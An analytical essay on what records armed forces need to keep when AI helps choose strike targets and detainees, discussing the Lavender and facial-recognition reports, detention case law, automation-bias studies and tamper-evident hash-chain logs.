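The record should state how each estimate of civilian harm was made. According to The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, the Israeli model relied mainly on phone use across a wider neighbourhood, whereas in earlier campaigns the military had commonly watched the specific building. The IDF (2025) replied that claims about its operations in those weeks were inaccurate or lacked context. A neighbourhood average can be correct and still be badly wrong about one house, for instance if relatives have gathered there or the phones have no power. An investigator who has only the number "3" can't tell whether somebody counted three people or a formula produced the number.

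The file should also contain the commander's reasons in words. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (2026), an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, argues that heavy reliance on computed figures can displace the judgement that proportionality requires. Software usually produces a number only for the expected harm, so unless the commander writes down what the attack was meant to achieve, an investigator has nothing to weigh that number against.

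Facts can also get lost when one person passes information to another. In the process the IDF describes, the officers who identify a target do not decide whether to attack it, and professionals from several fields contribute before the commander decides. That separation allows more people to object, but it also means that the commander and the lawyer work from what others send them. The record therefore needs to include the version of the file that each of them received.

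### The weapon and the aftermath

Precautions include the choice of weapon, so the record should give the reason for that choice. In +972's April 2024 investigation of Lavender, which the AI Incident Database reprints, intelligence officers said that the army preferred unguided bombs for alleged junior militants because guided ones were expensive and scarce. The army replied, in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), that it chooses munitions on operational and humanitarian grounds, that aircraft systems calculate an accurate release point for unguided bombs, and that a clear majority of the munitions it uses are guided. A one-line reason, entered when planners chose the bomb, would show which account was true of a strike on a given house.

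The record should also include the time the target was last observed, because a force must cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. After the strike, the most useful entry is often one that arrives late, such as a hospital's list of the dead. Staff should attach it to the original file so that "no civilian deaths seen" is not the only finding there.

### A worked example: a building and a three-year-old image

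In this invented case, an air force bombs a two-storey building on 9 June 2026. An armed group used to repair rocket launchers there but left in 2024. A baker then took over the ground floor and his family moved in upstairs. Six of them die in the strike. The full record of the strike follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source data | Satellite image taken on 4 May 2023, two launchers in the yard. Newest image in the archive: 21 May 2026, not opened. |
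| Model | Building classifier, version 4.2. Threshold 0.60, lowered from 0.75 on 1 June by the head of the targeting cell. Wrong in 12 of 100 tests, all on images less than six months old. |
| Output | 6 June, 21:10: "military workshop", 0.68. Lower-ranked: "commercial", 0.27; "dwelling", 0.05. |
| Screen | Label and score on the map. Image date in a side menu. No warning about age. |
| Review | Analyst A, 7 June, 08:14:05 to 08:15:50. Opened the image but not the side menu. Changed nothing. Note: "launchers visible". |
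| Civilian harm estimate | No deaths expected at 02:00. Assumes an empty workshop. |
| Legal advice | Lawyer B, 8 June. Received the label, the note and the estimate. Advised that a night attack would be lawful. |
| Approval | Commander C, 8 June, 22:40. Advantage: stops repair of launchers. |
| Weapon | One guided 227-kilogram bomb. Last video 01:58, street empty. Released 02:06, hit two metres from the aim point. |
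| Post-strike assessment | 9 June: building destroyed, no civilian deaths seen. 14 June: hospital report of six deaths attached. |

The bomb hit the building the commander had chosen, so the mistake came earlier. The analyst's image was three years old, although the archive had one taken 19 days before the strike. She wrote "launchers visible" without opening the menu that showed the date, and she may have believed the image was current. The lawyer and the commander received her note without the date.

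An investigator could reasonably conclude that the commander's decision made sense given the file he had, but that the force still failed to take a feasible precaution, since opening the newer image would have taken a minute. The record also points to two people who never handled this target. One designed a screen that hid the date, and the other lowered the threshold, which allowed a score of 0.68 to reach the analyst. The test result doesn't show that the system was reliable on older images, because the testers used only recent ones.

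Now remove two fields, the image's date and the details of the review. The source entry becomes "satellite image" and the review entry becomes "confirmed by Analyst A". Every step still has something written beside it, and the file looks complete. But the investigator can no longer answer these questions:

- Was the information out of date? The estimate, the advice and the approval all depend on an image that could be a week old.
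- Did the analyst check anything? "Confirmed" could mean an hour's study or one click.
- Was the error hers? Without a list of what she opened, nobody can tell whether she ignored the date or never saw it, and she can't defend herself either.
- Which other targets have the same fault? Nobody can search the list for old images.

Some of this can be recovered. If the picture survives, a specialist might date it by comparing it with others of the same street. But nobody can work out afterwards that Analyst A took 105 seconds. Months later, knowing that six people died, the analyst may sincerely remember taking longer.

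### Why one strike's record is not enough

Even the full record of one strike can't show whether 105 seconds was a lapse on a busy morning or the cell's normal practice. That requires totals across many strikes, as in this invented comparison of two targeting cells that use the same software for a month.

| | North cell | South cell |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations from the software | 600 | 600 |
| Rejected by analysts | 90 (15%) | 3 (0.5%) |
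| Median review time | 11 minutes | 25 seconds |
| Reviews in which the analyst opened the source image | 570 (95%) | 48 (8%) |

Suppose tests show that one nomination in ten is wrong, so each cell received about 60 wrong ones. South rejected three nominations, so it missed at least 57 of the wrong ones. Its detection rate, Wolf's term for the share of errors that a reviewer catches, is therefore at most 5%. North may have caught all 60, but its 90 rejections don't prove it, since some of them could have been real targets.

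Investigators couldn't see this in any single file from South. Each file would contain a name, a time and a confirmation, and a 25-second review may be enough for a rocket launcher in an open field. A low rejection rate doesn't prove carelessness either, because three rejections in 600 might be about right if an earlier team has already removed the weak nominations. Investigators therefore need the error rate of the list as the analysts receive it.

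Totals across many targets matter legally as well as statistically. The committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing, quoted by Wolf, said that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about potential targets. Whether a system is effective depends on how it performs over many targets. Wolf also argues that using a method with an extremely high rate of false flags may amount to an indiscriminate attack if operators do not correct them.

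Ojewale and colleagues make a similar point with a hypothetical hospital case, in which software drafts doctors' notes, some patients miss follow-up care, and the safety team needs to know how often doctors accepted the drafts with hardly any edits. For strikes, a force should be able to produce at least monthly figures for nominations, rejections and review times, a dated record of every threshold change, and a comparison of expected and reported deaths. If planners expected 40 civilian deaths across 200 strikes and hospitals reported 300 deaths, the planners of the next strike had reason to distrust the method used to estimate them.

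### Lavender: reported totals and a denial

The dispute over Lavender is largely about totals that only the army could supply.

In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak describe the system as they understand it. It starts from a small number of confirmed militants and treats everyone else as unlabelled. It then measures how closely each person's phone, movement, payment and family data resemble those of the known militants, and converts this into a score from 1 to 100. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many people become targets. The scores also depend on the starting cases. According to Fortune (2024), the data reportedly included some Palestinian civil defence workers, in which case a rescue worker's habits could have raised a score.

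The best-known figures come from +972's investigation, which relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender's list reportedly held as many as 37,000 people at one point, and the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer, quoted in Longreads (2024), spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

Taken at face value, those numbers mean that about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Checking all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one officer about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. The check would have removed only the women. If 100 names in 1,000 were wrong and 20 of those belonged to women, the check would remove those 20 and leave 80 mistaken names among the other 980, so the error rate would fall only from 10% to about 8%.

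The figures are less certain than that arithmetic suggests. Fortune said it could not verify the officers' account. The Lieber Institute describes the 37,000 as recommendations generated over six weeks, whereas The National's *Data-driven deaths* describes them as people profiled in the systems, and a profile isn't necessarily a recommendation. The 10% also needs a definition. It must describe errors among the people on the list or in some sample of them, because a tenth of Gaza's 2.3 million residents is far more than 37,000. If it came from a sample, the size of that sample would determine how far to trust the figure.

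The army denies most of the account. In a 2024 statement, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said the army does not use AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. By its public account, Lavender has the same limit as the Gospel, so being in the database cannot by itself make someone a target. But in its reply to The National, the army said the tool "creates a recommendation" for whom an intelligence officer should look into. This is closer to what the officers described than "simply a database" implies, although it still leaves room for a proper check afterwards. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army doesn't appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

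The 20-second figure is also disputed. The National presents it as the time allowed for "time constrained targets", which the army must strike quickly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls the early reports of seconds-long decisions "likely incorrect" and cites later reporting that traced the problem to the confidence levels commanders accepted. If that is right, responsibility would move from the analysts to whoever set those levels. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully test the claims unless the army gives them access to its systems.

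Under the army's own rules, inclusion in the database is never enough to justify an attack, so the file of every person attacked should contain other evidence that an analyst examined. An investigator with access could test this by counting the files that don't. The times at which each file was opened and closed would settle the argument about whether analysts spent only 20 seconds on it.

A dated history of the threshold would show whether any rise in the number of people approved as targets came from better intelligence or a lower threshold. Ben Daniel relays a report in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth that about 48 hours into the war the chief of staff told Benjamin Netanyahu the air force had hit 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why not 5,000, and was told the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. The army said it had attacked 15,000 by the 35th day, more than 400 a day. Many of those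 were buildings, which Lavender does not propose, so the total does not establish that the number of approved people also grew. Chris Daniels, a former British officer who spoke to The National, said the required confidence varied with the target, from perhaps 95% for a minor figure to as low as 60% for a senior one.

Common Dreams relays a finding by +972, Local Call and The Guardian that by May 2025 Israeli military intelligence had listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, which was 17% of Gaza's recorded toll of 52,928. Counting fighters the army never identified by name would raise that share, and the figure can't establish whether any one attack was lawful. But it gives investigators a reason to ask for the estimates behind the strikes and compare them with the results.

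### Do reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

Recording a review time makes sense only if it helps to show whether someone was thinking. Experiments on automation bias support a cautious yes.

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education who took the same test in 2022. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which the experimenters attributed to either an AI or a human analyst and described as either well tested or still in testing. Some of the advice was wrong. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

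Cadets changed their answers in 14% of the advised rounds, and members of the public did so in 23%. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser was well tested, but that information hardly affected the public. The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer by eye. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of those rounds, and cadets did so less often.

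The researchers tentatively attribute the difference to military education, but skill at the task could also explain it. In practice rounds, the cadets correctly identified 77% of the aircraft and the public only 52%, which is close to guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets were also volunteers classifying pictures for a small course bonus, so their results can't show how an analyst performs after reviewing hundreds of names in a shift.

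The method would be useful to a targeting cell. Because participants answered before they saw any advice, the researchers could tell when the advice had changed someone's mind. An ordinary review log can't show this, since the analyst sees the AI's label and the image together. For a sample of nominations, a force could hide the label, log the analyst's own reading, and then reveal the label. Doing this for every target would be slow, but a few dozen a month would show how much independent checking the analysts do.

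*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the answer, and the evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. The four that found no bias all tested experts on familiar work. Analysts are experts with a lot at stake, so the laboratory figures may overstate the problem. But most of the studies that found bias involved hard predictions, and judging from phone data whether a stranger belongs to an armed group is also hard.

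Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors with software that was constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. If a cell's review times shorten as its software improves, its analysts may be reacting sensibly, or they may have stopped checking the software's output. The detection rate would distinguish the two, and a force can measure it by giving analysts old cases to which it already knows the answers.

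### Does recording slow the force down?

Commanders can object that filling in each field of the log takes time away from checking targets or protecting troops. Wolf's reading of "feasible" gives the objection legal weight, because a state may weigh slower operations and extra staff against a precaution's benefit to civilians, and must take the precaution when the benefit is greater. A log benefits civilians only after the strike it describes, when it supports an investigation or corrects a database, so the duty to investigate is a stronger legal basis for most of these fields than the duty to verify targets.

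Recording takes much less effort if the software does it. The software already holds the source, the model version, the score and the display, and it can log who signed in, what they opened and when they finished. Ojewale and colleagues built an open-source tool that records similar events in language-model systems, to show that audit trails are possible with modest overhead. They designed it for organisations such as banks and hospitals, but a forward base with an unreliable connection would need to store entries locally and send them later.

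A person still has to fill in the fields for the analyst's reason, the assumptions behind the harm estimate, and the expected advantage. Suppose three people each write for one minute per target. At the pace of the US campaign against Iran, about 340 targets a day, that comes to 17 hours of work across the whole command, or roughly two extra staff. On the first day, with more than 1,000 targets, it would be about 50 hours. This added work is small compared with the staff time that Maven saves.

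A more serious difficulty is that people can fill in a field without thinking. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, a study of AI agents that act on a user's behalf, warn that constant requests for approval produce habit, fatigue and superficial consent. Of the 63 public papers and documents they examined about such agents, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, and only four clearly showed an independent check of the result. Designers of targeting software could easily favor monitoring over checking too, since clicks are simple to log. A box marked "target verified" that an analyst ticks 600 times a month gives investigators nothing beyond the login record. A short reason in the analyst's own words is harder to write by reflex. Analysts could paste reasons too, but identical wording across hundreds of files would be evidence that they had.

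Staff may also resent being timed. Shi and DiFranzo cite research in which record-keeping raised fears of surveillance and met resistance at work. An analyst who knows that short reviews look bad can leave a file open without reading it. Investigators should therefore read review times alongside the sources opened and the suggestions rejected. A force that punished analysts for short review times alone would soon make those records useless.

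Urgency justifies a lighter record, so the automatic entries are enough until any immediate danger has passed. If an analyst writes the reason later, the system should stamp it with the time of writing, so that an investigator can tell whether it was written within the hour or after the hospital's list arrived.

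## What should be recorded when AI helps decide who is detained

A force that detains someone usually has more time to keep records than one that launches a strike, and the detainee can dispute the reasons if he knows what they are. But software can still contribute to detaining the wrong person, and some detainees die in custody. When one does, an investigator needs to know how the force chose him and what happened to him during his detention.

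### How software picks people out

The most visible method is face recognition at checkpoints. *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law* (Rosenzweig and Pacholska, 2025) explains that the software finds a face in a picture, converts measurements of its features into a mathematical "faceprint", and compares that with the faceprints in a database. If the similarity score is above a threshold, the operator sees a match. Face recognition is less accurate than fingerprints or iris scans, but it works at a distance and without the person's cooperation. Armed forces began using biometrics on a large scale in Afghanistan more than two decades ago, and Ukraine has used face recognition to identify prisoners of war and the dead.

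A face match suggests only who somebody is. The reason for stopping him comes from a watch list, which may include him because of an informant's tip, a captured document or a risk score like Lavender's. He can therefore be wrongly detained because the software mistakes him for someone else, or because it correctly recognises him but the list wrongly describes him as a fighter.

Other systems analyse phones and messages. Al-Haq, a Palestinian rights group that is strongly critical of Israel, says in *Artificial Intelligence, Cultural Rights, and the Right to Development* that the Israeli military has used AI to search intercepted communications for "suspicious" speech or behaviour. The group also says that face-recognition databases in the West Bank help determine who may pass a checkpoint and whom soldiers search or question. It relies here largely on reports by Amnesty International and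 journalists. Lahmann (2025), in *Self-determination in the age of algorithmic warfare*, describes software that looks for anomalies, meaning behaviour that departs from the usual pattern. Such software might flag a man who starts taking a new route to work, even if he is no threat to anyone.

### The detention of Mosab Abu Toha

On 19 November 2023, Israeli soldiers at a checkpoint in central Gaza separated the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha from other travellers and made him put down his young son, according to Israel Hayom (2024). About half an hour later they called him by name. According to his account in Firstpost's *Israel used Google Photos, facial recognition to identify Gazans*, soldiers handcuffed, blindfolded and beat him, interrogated him for two days, then released him and called his detention a "mistake". He has no ties to Hamas.

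In March 2024 a New York Times investigation connected his detention to a face-recognition programme. L'Orient Today's *Israel is using facial recognition in Gaza* reported that the military had set up the programme to find Israeli hostages and later extended it to people it associated with militant groups. According to Ynetnews' *Israel deploys extensive facial recognition in Gaza to locate terrorists*, three Israeli intelligence officials confirmed the programme anonymously. Firstpost relays an officer's claim that soldiers relied on the system without questioning it and detained many civilians it had wrongly flagged. These outlets all draw on the same investigation, so their agreement does not corroborate it.

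The Israeli military declined to discuss its capabilities with the newspaper and said it made significant efforts to minimise harm to uninvolved people. When it released Abu Toha in 2023, it said it had questioned him because of intelligence about contacts between several civilians and armed groups.

It remains unclear what went wrong. L'Orient Today attributes the misidentification partly to loose criteria for stopping people and to unreliable information from Palestinian sources. If so, the software may have recognised Abu Toha correctly and the list may have been wrong. An investigator could settle this with the checkpoint image, the photograph it matched and the source of the list entry. A higher threshold might have prevented the detention if the photograph showed another man, but not if it showed Abu Toha and the error was in what an informant had said about him.

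### How many wrong matches to expect

Rosenzweig and Pacholska report that face recognition can be right more than 99% of the time when it compares photographs taken for that purpose, but that the error rate can reach 20% or more when pictures are blurred or backgrounds are unclear. The 20% figure does not separate false matches, where the software confuses two people, from missed matches, where it fails to recognise someone. Here too, raising the threshold for a match reduces false matches but increases missed ones.

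The American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of 533 members of the US Congress through Amazon's facial recognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them with police mugshots. Amazon objected that the group had used a confidence threshold of 80%, when the company recommended 95% for police work. Rosenzweig and Pacholska know of no public information about what threshold any military uses on the battlefield.

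Even a very low false-match rate produces many wrong matches in a large crowd. Suppose that 50,000 people pass a checkpoint in a day and that 50 of them are on a watch list of 2,000 names. If the software recognises 80% of those 50 and has a false-match rate of 0.1%, it correctly identifies 40 people and wrongly matches about 50 other travellers with somebody on the list.

- Correct matches: 50 × 0.8 = 40.
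- Wrong matches: 49,950 × 0.001 = about 50.

The soldiers receive about 90 alerts, and 56% of them are for the wrong person. If only five people on the list pass that day, the software finds four of them and still produces about 50 wrong matches, so 93% of the alerts are wrong. If dust and poor light raise the false-match rate to 1%, there are about 500 wrong matches.

The example uses a rate of wrong matches per traveller, but a supplier may quote a rate per comparison, and the software compares every traveller with all 2,000 faces on the list. A rate of one in a million per comparison is 0.2% per traveller, or about 100 wrong matches a day. If the list doubles, so does the number of wrong matches. The log therefore needs to include the score, the threshold, the size of the list that day, and whether the rate is per traveller or per comparison.

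At these odds, a match may justify checking an identity card or taking fingerprints, but it is weak evidence for holding someone for months.

### Grounds for detention and review

The law permits different kinds of detention in war. Under the Third Geneva Convention, a force may hold prisoners of war until active hostilities end, without showing that each one is dangerous. If there is doubt about whether a captured fighter qualifies as a prisoner of war, a competent tribunal must decide.

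Civilians have more protection against internment, which is detention without criminal charge to prevent a threat. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, a state may intern a protected civilian in its own territory only if its security makes this "absolutely necessary" (Article 42), and in occupied territory only for "imperative reasons of security" (Article 78). Article 43 requires a court or administrative board to reconsider an internment under Article 42 as soon as possible, and then at least twice a year. Article 78 provides for an appeal and for periodic review, if possible every six months.

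These articles do not mention software. *Protecting civilians in good faith* (Henckaerts, 2025) introduces an updated commentary on the Convention, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published that year as a practical guide. The commentary is influential but not binding. The ICRC refers lawyers with questions about face recognition to the commentary on Article 27, which requires humane treatment but allows the security measures that war makes necessary.

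The text of the European Convention on Human Rights is stricter, because Article 5 lists the permitted grounds for detention and internment is not among them. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hassan v. the United Kingdom* (2014) reconciled the Convention with the law of armed conflict. In April 2003 British soldiers went to a house in southern Iraq to arrest a general in the Ba'ath Party's army. They found his younger brother, Tarek Hassan, on the roof with an AK-47 and took him to Camp Bucca, a US-run detention camp. After two interviews, his questioners concluded he was a case of "mistaken identity" and cleared him for release within 38 hours of his arrival.

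The Court found no violation. It held that in an international armed conflict, a state may rely on the Geneva Conventions' powers of detention without formally suspending Article 5, provided it asks the Court to take those powers into account. The detention must comply with humanitarian law and must not be arbitrary. The first review must come shortly after capture, with others at frequent intervals. The reviewing body must be impartial and follow a fair procedure, but it need not be a court.

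Four judges dissented on the right to liberty. They argued that Article 5's list is exhaustive and that Britain should have suspended the article openly, which would have let courts examine whether the suspension was justified. They also pointed out that civilians could remain interned indefinitely as long as the security reasons lasted. The majority limited its ruling to international armed conflicts, so a state fighting an armed group cannot assume that the ruling applies.

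In 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had detained civilians in occupied Ukraine without any legal basis or basic safeguards. According to the registry's summary, a general power to detain under humanitarian law is not enough in occupied territory, and domestic law must contain specific provisions and guidance. A force that detains people after software flags them would therefore be in a stronger position if its written rules stated what soldiers may do after a flag and what further evidence they need.

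Those rules should also ensure that reviews consider more than the score. If the board runs the same software on the same data six months later, it will probably get the same answer. The board needs the facts behind the score and any new information, including the detainee's reply.

### What the detainee needs to know

The European Court of Human Rights' 2009 judgment in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* gives the most useful guidance on disclosure. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without charge. A special tribunal reviewed each case and could consider secret evidence. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, could challenge that evidence on the detainee's behalf, but needed the tribunal's permission to speak to him after seeing it.

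The Court accepted that national security could justify keeping evidence secret. But the detainee had to know enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions. If the state alleges that he attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates, he can offer an alibi without knowing who informed on him.

The judges then compared what nine detainees had been able to learn. The Court found no violation for the five who knew of detailed allegations, such as meetings with named suspects on specific dates. It found a violation for the other four. Two of them knew that the case against them involved raising money, but not what evidence connected the money to terrorism. The other two knew little more than that they were accused of belonging to named extremist groups. Law Gazette's *Closed material* records that later in 2009 the House of Lords, then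 Britain's highest court, applied the same principle to control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts.

By this standard, telling a detainee that "software gave you a score of 87 out of 100" would be no better than alleging group membership, because he could not answer it. He could answer "a camera recorded you at the market on 3 May with this man", perhaps by proving that he was in hospital. The force could make that allegation without revealing how the software works or where the other cameras are, but only if it has kept a record of the events behind the score. If the score combines hundreds of small correlations and staff cannot state any specific allegation, that is a reason to doubt whether there are grounds to hold him.

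*A. and Others* concerned detention during a public emergency at home, not on a battlefield. *Hassan* requires a fair procedure for internees in an international armed conflict but does not specify how much they must be told about the case against them, so applying the 2009 standard from *A. and Others* to them is an inference.

### Why a death in custody is different

In battle, a soldier may lawfully kill an enemy fighter, and his own force may never learn who died. A detainee is out of the fight, so nobody may attack him. The force that holds him also knows where he is and controls who can reach him.

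Three legal consequences follow.

- **Jurisdiction is easier to establish.** In *Hassan*, the Court held that Tarek Hassan was within British jurisdiction from his capture until he got off the bus that took him from the camp. It rejected Britain's argument that active hostilities should make a difference.
- **The state has to explain the death.** When a detainee is injured or dies, the authorities normally have exclusive knowledge of what happened. They must give a "satisfactory and convincing explanation", and if they cannot, the Court may draw inferences against them.
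- **An inquiry does not depend on suspicion of a war crime.** Article 121 of the Third Geneva Convention and Article 131 of the Fourth require an immediate official inquiry into any death or serious injury that a guard, another detainee or anyone else caused or may have caused. They also require one whenever the cause of death is unknown.

The inquiry must take evidence from witnesses and report to the Protecting Power, a neutral state that looks after the interests of the detainee's side. If the inquiry indicates that someone is guilty, the detaining state must take steps to prosecute. These detailed rules apply in international armed conflicts, including occupation.

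Neither article expressly requires the inquiry to examine why the person was in custody. An investigation under human rights law might have to, because it can extend to the planning that led to a death. If interrogators beat a man to death because a face match led them to believe he was a bomb-maker, the match is part of the explanation.

#### What the Camp Bucca records could prove

Tarek Hassan did not die in custody. On 1 September 2003 a stranger phoned one of his cousins to say that a body had been found near Samara, about 700 kilometres from the camp. According to his brother, the body had eight bullet wounds and still carried the camp's identity tag. His family said they had not heard from him since his capture.

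Only Britain had access to most of the evidence about his detention, so the Court required it to show that he had left the camp safely. British lawyers took about three months to find him in the database because a clerk had left out the name "Hassan". He had a different number in each of three systems. An entry made on 4 May recorded his release on 2 May, a check on 12 May found him absent, and the American system did not record his release until 17 May. Britain did not send his details to the Red Cross until 25 July, because staff had been updating a computer system.

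The Court nevertheless concluded that he had probably left the camp on 2 May. It saw no reason to doubt that the records were authentic, and they were consistent with a British order to release most detainees. It also found it unsurprising that nobody could remember one man among thousands several years later. He died four months after his release, in an area that British forces did not control, and nothing suggested British involvement, so the Court held that Britain had no duty to investigate his death.

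If he had died in the camp on 5 May, the same records would have been much weaker, since they would have shown him as already free. British orders contained a good safeguard against this. Staff had to check each detainee's wristband, face and digital profile before release, then compare the database with the people still in the camp. If anyone was neither there nor recorded as released, a board of inquiry had to find out what had happened.

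Failing to account for detainees can itself violate their families' rights. In its 2025 judgment on Ukraine, the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia's persistent refusal to account for missing people had caused their relatives suffering that amounted to inhuman and degrading treatment.

### The record of a detention

The following list, like the one for strikes, is an inference, in this case from the Geneva Conventions and the judgments above.

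| Record | What it should contain | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data matched | The checkpoint image, message or phone data, with its time and place, and the photograph or profile it matched | Did the software pick out the wrong person? |
| Watch-list entry | Who added the name, when, and on what evidence | Was the right person on the list for a bad reason? |
| Software | Version, score, threshold, size of the list, false-match rate in similar conditions | How likely was a wrong match? |
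| Other candidates | The next-best matches and their scores | Did staff overlook someone equally likely? |
| Human check | Who compared the images, what else they checked, any doubts | Did anyone verify his identity independently? |
| Reason for detention | The legal ground, the specific facts, what staff told the detainee and how he replied | Was the detention lawful, and could he challenge it? |
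| Reviews | Date, members, evidence they saw, decision and reasons | Were the reviews prompt and impartial? |
| Transfers and release | Time, place, identity check, and the officers who handed him over and received him | Who was responsible for him when he died? |
| Health and custody | Medical examinations, injuries, cell moves, interrogations, guards on duty, video | How did he die? |

The record should include lower-ranked candidates, just as it should include a building's lower-ranked labels, because they show when the choice was close. For example, the software might score a wanted man at 0.91 and his brother, who is in the database but not wanted, at 0.90.

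As with a strike, the human check should use evidence that the software did not use, such as fingerprints or a neighbour's identification.

Medical staff should examine the detainee on arrival, after interrogations, and before transfer or release. Without the first examination, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the detainee was injured before or after his capture. Every custody entry should show when the event happened and when someone recorded it. The Court could see from the two times in the Camp Bucca database that staff had entered the release two days late.

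When one force hands a detainee to another, it should send his file with him and keep a copy. The agreement between Britain, the United States and Australia on detainees in Iraq made the receiving force responsible for accurate records and gave the capturing force a right to inspect them. Those terms were sensible, but Tarek Hassan was recorded under different numbers and with different release dates, which shows that each detainee also needs a single identifier throughout his detention.

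### When a wrong match outlives its correction

Forces and agencies share biometric data, so they can also share mistakes. Rosenzweig and Pacholska describe a method called "ping and ring", in which an agency asks others whether a faceprint is in their databases (the ping), then contacts those that answer yes to request the data (the ring).

Suppose a checkpoint camera wrongly matches a farmer with a wanted bomb-maker. The army detains him and shares the match with an ally and a police force, which copy it into their own systems. Two days later, fingerprints prove the match was wrong. The army releases the farmer and deletes the match from its database, but the other two copies remain, and a month later police stop him at another checkpoint.

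The evidence against a farmer mistaken for a bomb-maker may look stronger over time. An officer who finds his name in two databases may think that two agencies identified him independently, when both copied the same error. If staff saved the farmer's checkpoint photograph under the bomb-maker's name, the software will compare the farmer with a picture of himself. His match score might rise from 0.83 to 0.99, so a higher threshold would not protect him.

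Deleting the match does not solve this problem. It removes the evidence an investigator would need, and the army may import the error again from its ally. Instead, the army should mark the match as wrong, keep it out of searches for suspects, and record who corrected it and why. To make the correction reach every copy, the record needs:

- a unique number for the match, which stays with every copy and with any photograph, score or list entry that staff derive from it;
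- the name of every agency that received it, and the date;
- a correction notice to each of those agencies, with their confirmation that they have acted on it;
- an expiry date, after which the match lapses unless someone renews it with new evidence.

The army cannot force an ally to correct its database. But if the ally has not confirmed the correction, the army's log will show that the farmer is still at risk, and staff can give him a document stating that the match was wrong. If he later dies in the ally's custody, investigators will be able to see from the same log that the ally had received the correction.

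## Preserving the log and the model so that a past output can be checked

The army's log of corrections helps an investigator only if it still exists, unaltered, when the farmer's family complains. The same is true of the record of a strike. An administrator can usually edit an ordinary database without leaving a trace, so a court has little reason to trust a log that a state produces from one years later. An investigator may also want to rerun the software to check whether it gives the logged output, which is possible only if somebody kept the model and its data.

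### How a hash chain exposes a change

A log is tamper-evident if anyone who checks it can detect later changes, though this doesn't prevent them. The usual method uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string called a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a very different one. Fingerprints from SHA-256, a common hash function, have 64 characters.

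In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint of the entry before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the fingerprint of entry i, and h(i−1) is the fingerprint of the previous entry. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value in place of h(i−1), such as the word "GENESIS" in Ojewale and colleagues' tool.

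The table applies this to three entries from the invented strike on the baker's building. The fingerprints are also invented and are shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Record | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint recalculated after an edit to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 June, 21:10: "military workshop", 0.68 | 8c41 | 8c41 |
| 2 | 7 June: Analyst A reviewed the image from 08:14:05 to 08:15:50 | e27a | 5d03 |
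| 3 | 8 June, 22:40: Commander C approved | 19f6 | b988 |

After the hospital reports six deaths, someone changes 08:15:50 to 08:45:50 in entry 2, so that a review of 105 seconds seems to have lasted half an hour. An investigator recalculates the entry's fingerprint and gets 5d03, but the log contains e27a, so she knows that something changed. If the editor also replaced e27a with 5d03, entry 3's fingerprint, 19f6, no longer matches, because it was calculated from e27a. To hide the edit, he must recalculate every later fingerprint, which takes a computer a moment. The log is then consistent again but ends in b988 instead of 19f6, so only someone who kept a copy of 19f6 can detect the edit.

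Everyone who checks the chain must feed exactly the same characters into the hash function. *PALA-1 Audit Records* (2026), a proposed technical standard, avoids a common text format for this reason. That format's usual number type cannot hold a clock time in nanoseconds exactly, so two correct programs could produce different characters for the same record. An ally's investigator might then conclude that a genuine log was false.

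### Cutting off the end

If somebody deletes entry 3 instead of editing entry 2, the first two entries still form a valid chain, and the log looks as if nobody approved the strike. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system that screens genetic designs, explains that the beginning of any valid chain is itself a valid chain. A checker therefore needs the latest fingerprint and the number of entries from an independent source.

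Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested this on a log of 10,000 entries. They edited or deleted an entry at ten positions, including the last two. The chain alone exposed every change except the one at the final entry. They caught all ten when the software also sealed the entries in batches of 100.

The outside copy does little good if its keeper answers to the commander who ordered the strike. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that an operator who runs the tamper-evident log still has to be trusted. An inspectorate or a court registry could hold the copies. Each SHA-256 fingerprint is 32 bytes and tells its keeper nothing about the target, so secrecy is a poor reason to refuse. If the force sent one after every strike, the keeper could count the strikes, but the force can avoid this by sending one every ten minutes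 whether or not there has been a strike. Nobody could then remove more than the last ten minutes of the log without being caught.

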